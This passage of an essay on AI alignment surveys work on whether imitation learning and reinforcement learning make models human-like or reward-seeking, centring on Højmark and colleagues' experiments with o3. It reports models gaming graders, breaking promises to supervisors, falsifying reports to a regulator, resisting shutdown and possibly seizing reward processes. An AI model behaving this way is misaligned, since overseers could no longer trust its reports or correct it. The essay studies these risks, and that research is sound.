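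People are the strongest evidence that consequentialism need not lead to ruthlessness. Byrnes accepts that people pursue goals effectively without being ruthless, and he attributes this to their evolved social instincts. His own research, described in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, takes those instincts as a possible starting point for safe AI. But he doubts that imitation could preserve their effects through an unlimited amount of learning from results.

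### How much human-likeness safety requires

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith asks what follows if training produces strange motives. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that such motives would be fatal, because a superintelligence would remake the world to suit them and leave nothing that people value. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen with a system that pursued long-term outcomes with unlimited power, since its values would have to be exactly right.

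He thinks developers should aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as deceiving people to gain power. The system does not have to refuse for human reasons, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually encounters. Similarly, image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses, even though specially altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool them.

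Imitation still helps, because pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty early. Natural selection could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because people had no concept of genes until recently. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks a concept learned early is more likely to shape what the model wants. He adds that people who treat Sydney's behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe should also consider how rare similar incidents have been since.

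An AI system could be too human-like. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and a perfect imitation of a person would presumably resist being shut down or having its values changed. Bengio and colleagues worry about this resistance. Developers may therefore want a system that has a human concept of honesty but, unlike a human, is indifferent to being switched off.

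Carlsmith admits that refusals may not be enough. A system with long-term goals may look for the nearest action that its refusals do not cover, and that action may be just as harmful. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new situation. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems with such motives.

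### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a *grader*, usually an automated process that scores the model's behaviour. Pretraining penalizes a model for departing from what people wrote, but reinforcement learning does so only if the departure lowers its score. A model may therefore learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

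Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed:

1. They generated about 9,200 documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
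3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

If f is one of the two options, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority does not) − (rate of f when the preferences are swapped)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The documents had to describe two authorities that disagreed, because a model trained on documents about only one tended to act as if the others agreed with it. The documents described what the authorities rewarded but not how AI systems behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

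The researchers applied this method to several stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model with reinforcement learning but no safety training. They first used style choices in code, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test had more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

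| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. The documents therefore mainly made it honest when it believed honesty would score well. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a test where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

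This is closer to having a goal than most of what language models have shown in tests of their preferences. The late model kept or broke its promise depending on which it believed would score well, so it changed its means to suit the outcome. But the model faced no unexpected obstacles to a high score in these tests. The tests also cannot show whether it valued the score for its own sake or as a way to protect something else.

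This behaviour may resemble that of people. Employees break promises when they believe their employer rewards results, and soccer players dive when they expect the referee to award a penalty. The model could have learned from human text how people please those who judge them, and reinforcement learning could then have made the behaviour more common.

The effect is not universal. In an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the gap for one coding choice rose from 33 to 86 points, but the increase was much smaller in a second model that had a weaker tendency to cheat. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result with Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a single model, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in important ways,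 but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always make models seek reward.

### Which traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was rare at first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's starting point affects training, including a "rich-get-richer" effect.

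An invented example shows how variety and the starting point can interact. Suppose a model begins with a separate habit for each kind of task, and seeks reward in only about one attempt in a thousand. Both approaches score equally well. Each round of training adds 1 per cent to the weight of every approach that works on the task in that round. A habit therefore gains only in rounds on its own task, while reward-seeking gains in all of them. After 1,000 rounds, the results are:

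| Kinds of task | Rounds that strengthen each habit | Attempts that seek reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 500 | 13 |
| 10 | 100 | 89 |
| 100 | 10 | 95 |

When there is only one kind of task, the model keeps the proportions it acquired by imitation, but with a hundred kinds, the initial rarity of reward-seeking makes little difference. Real training is far messier, and a model that has to infer what a grader will reward may often guess wrong.

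Variety had the opposite effect in Langosco's video game, where moving the coin helped agents learn to seek it. But moving the coin cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks whatever earns the reward, because the coin and the reward always go together in training. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. Training cannot use scores to penalise a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader.

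Reinforcement learning can also strengthen traits that developers want. In 2026 OpenAI used it to reward truthfulness, acceptance of correction and similar traits in realistic scenarios, and the models improved on several tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after only 100 training steps. The model improved in areas outside its training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less, possibly because their training data were not good enough or they had less room to improve. A reward-seeker that recognised what these tests measured could also have done better on them, so repeating Højmark's experiment on models trained this way would be useful.

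### Systems that are no longer pure imitators

The leading language models of late 2026 learn first from human text and then through reinforcement learning, so they are not pure imitators. According to Højmark and colleagues, every leading laboratory is expanding its use of reinforcement learning.

Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety does not cover current models, which have learned from rewards as well as from people. The argument relies on training that makes a system as human-like as possible. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with training that makes an agent as competent as possible, and they think a sufficiently competent agent that planned over the long term would probably cause human extinction under plausible conditions. Current models fall somewhere between the two, since a reward for passing a set of coding tests does not necessarily produce a long-term planner.

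Reinforcement learning also changes the argument made by Bengio and colleagues. It can weaken a human flaw as well as amplify it, so a model need not have human flaws to the same degree as humans. But rewards also create a separate danger. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that the best way for an agent to maximise reward, where this is possible, is to seize control of the reward process and protect itself. A model that learned how to deceive from human text could gain a reason to do so from its rewards.

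Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators more leniently than long-term planners, so that disputes about imitators do not delay restrictions on planners. Training that mixes imitation with reinforcement learning makes the two hard to separate. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning changed one small model's behaviour across several areas, while Olmo's reinforcement learning produced no detectable reward-seeking. The amount of reinforcement learning therefore does not reliably predict its effect, and a regulator would also need tests of the model at several stages, like those Højmark's team ran on o3.
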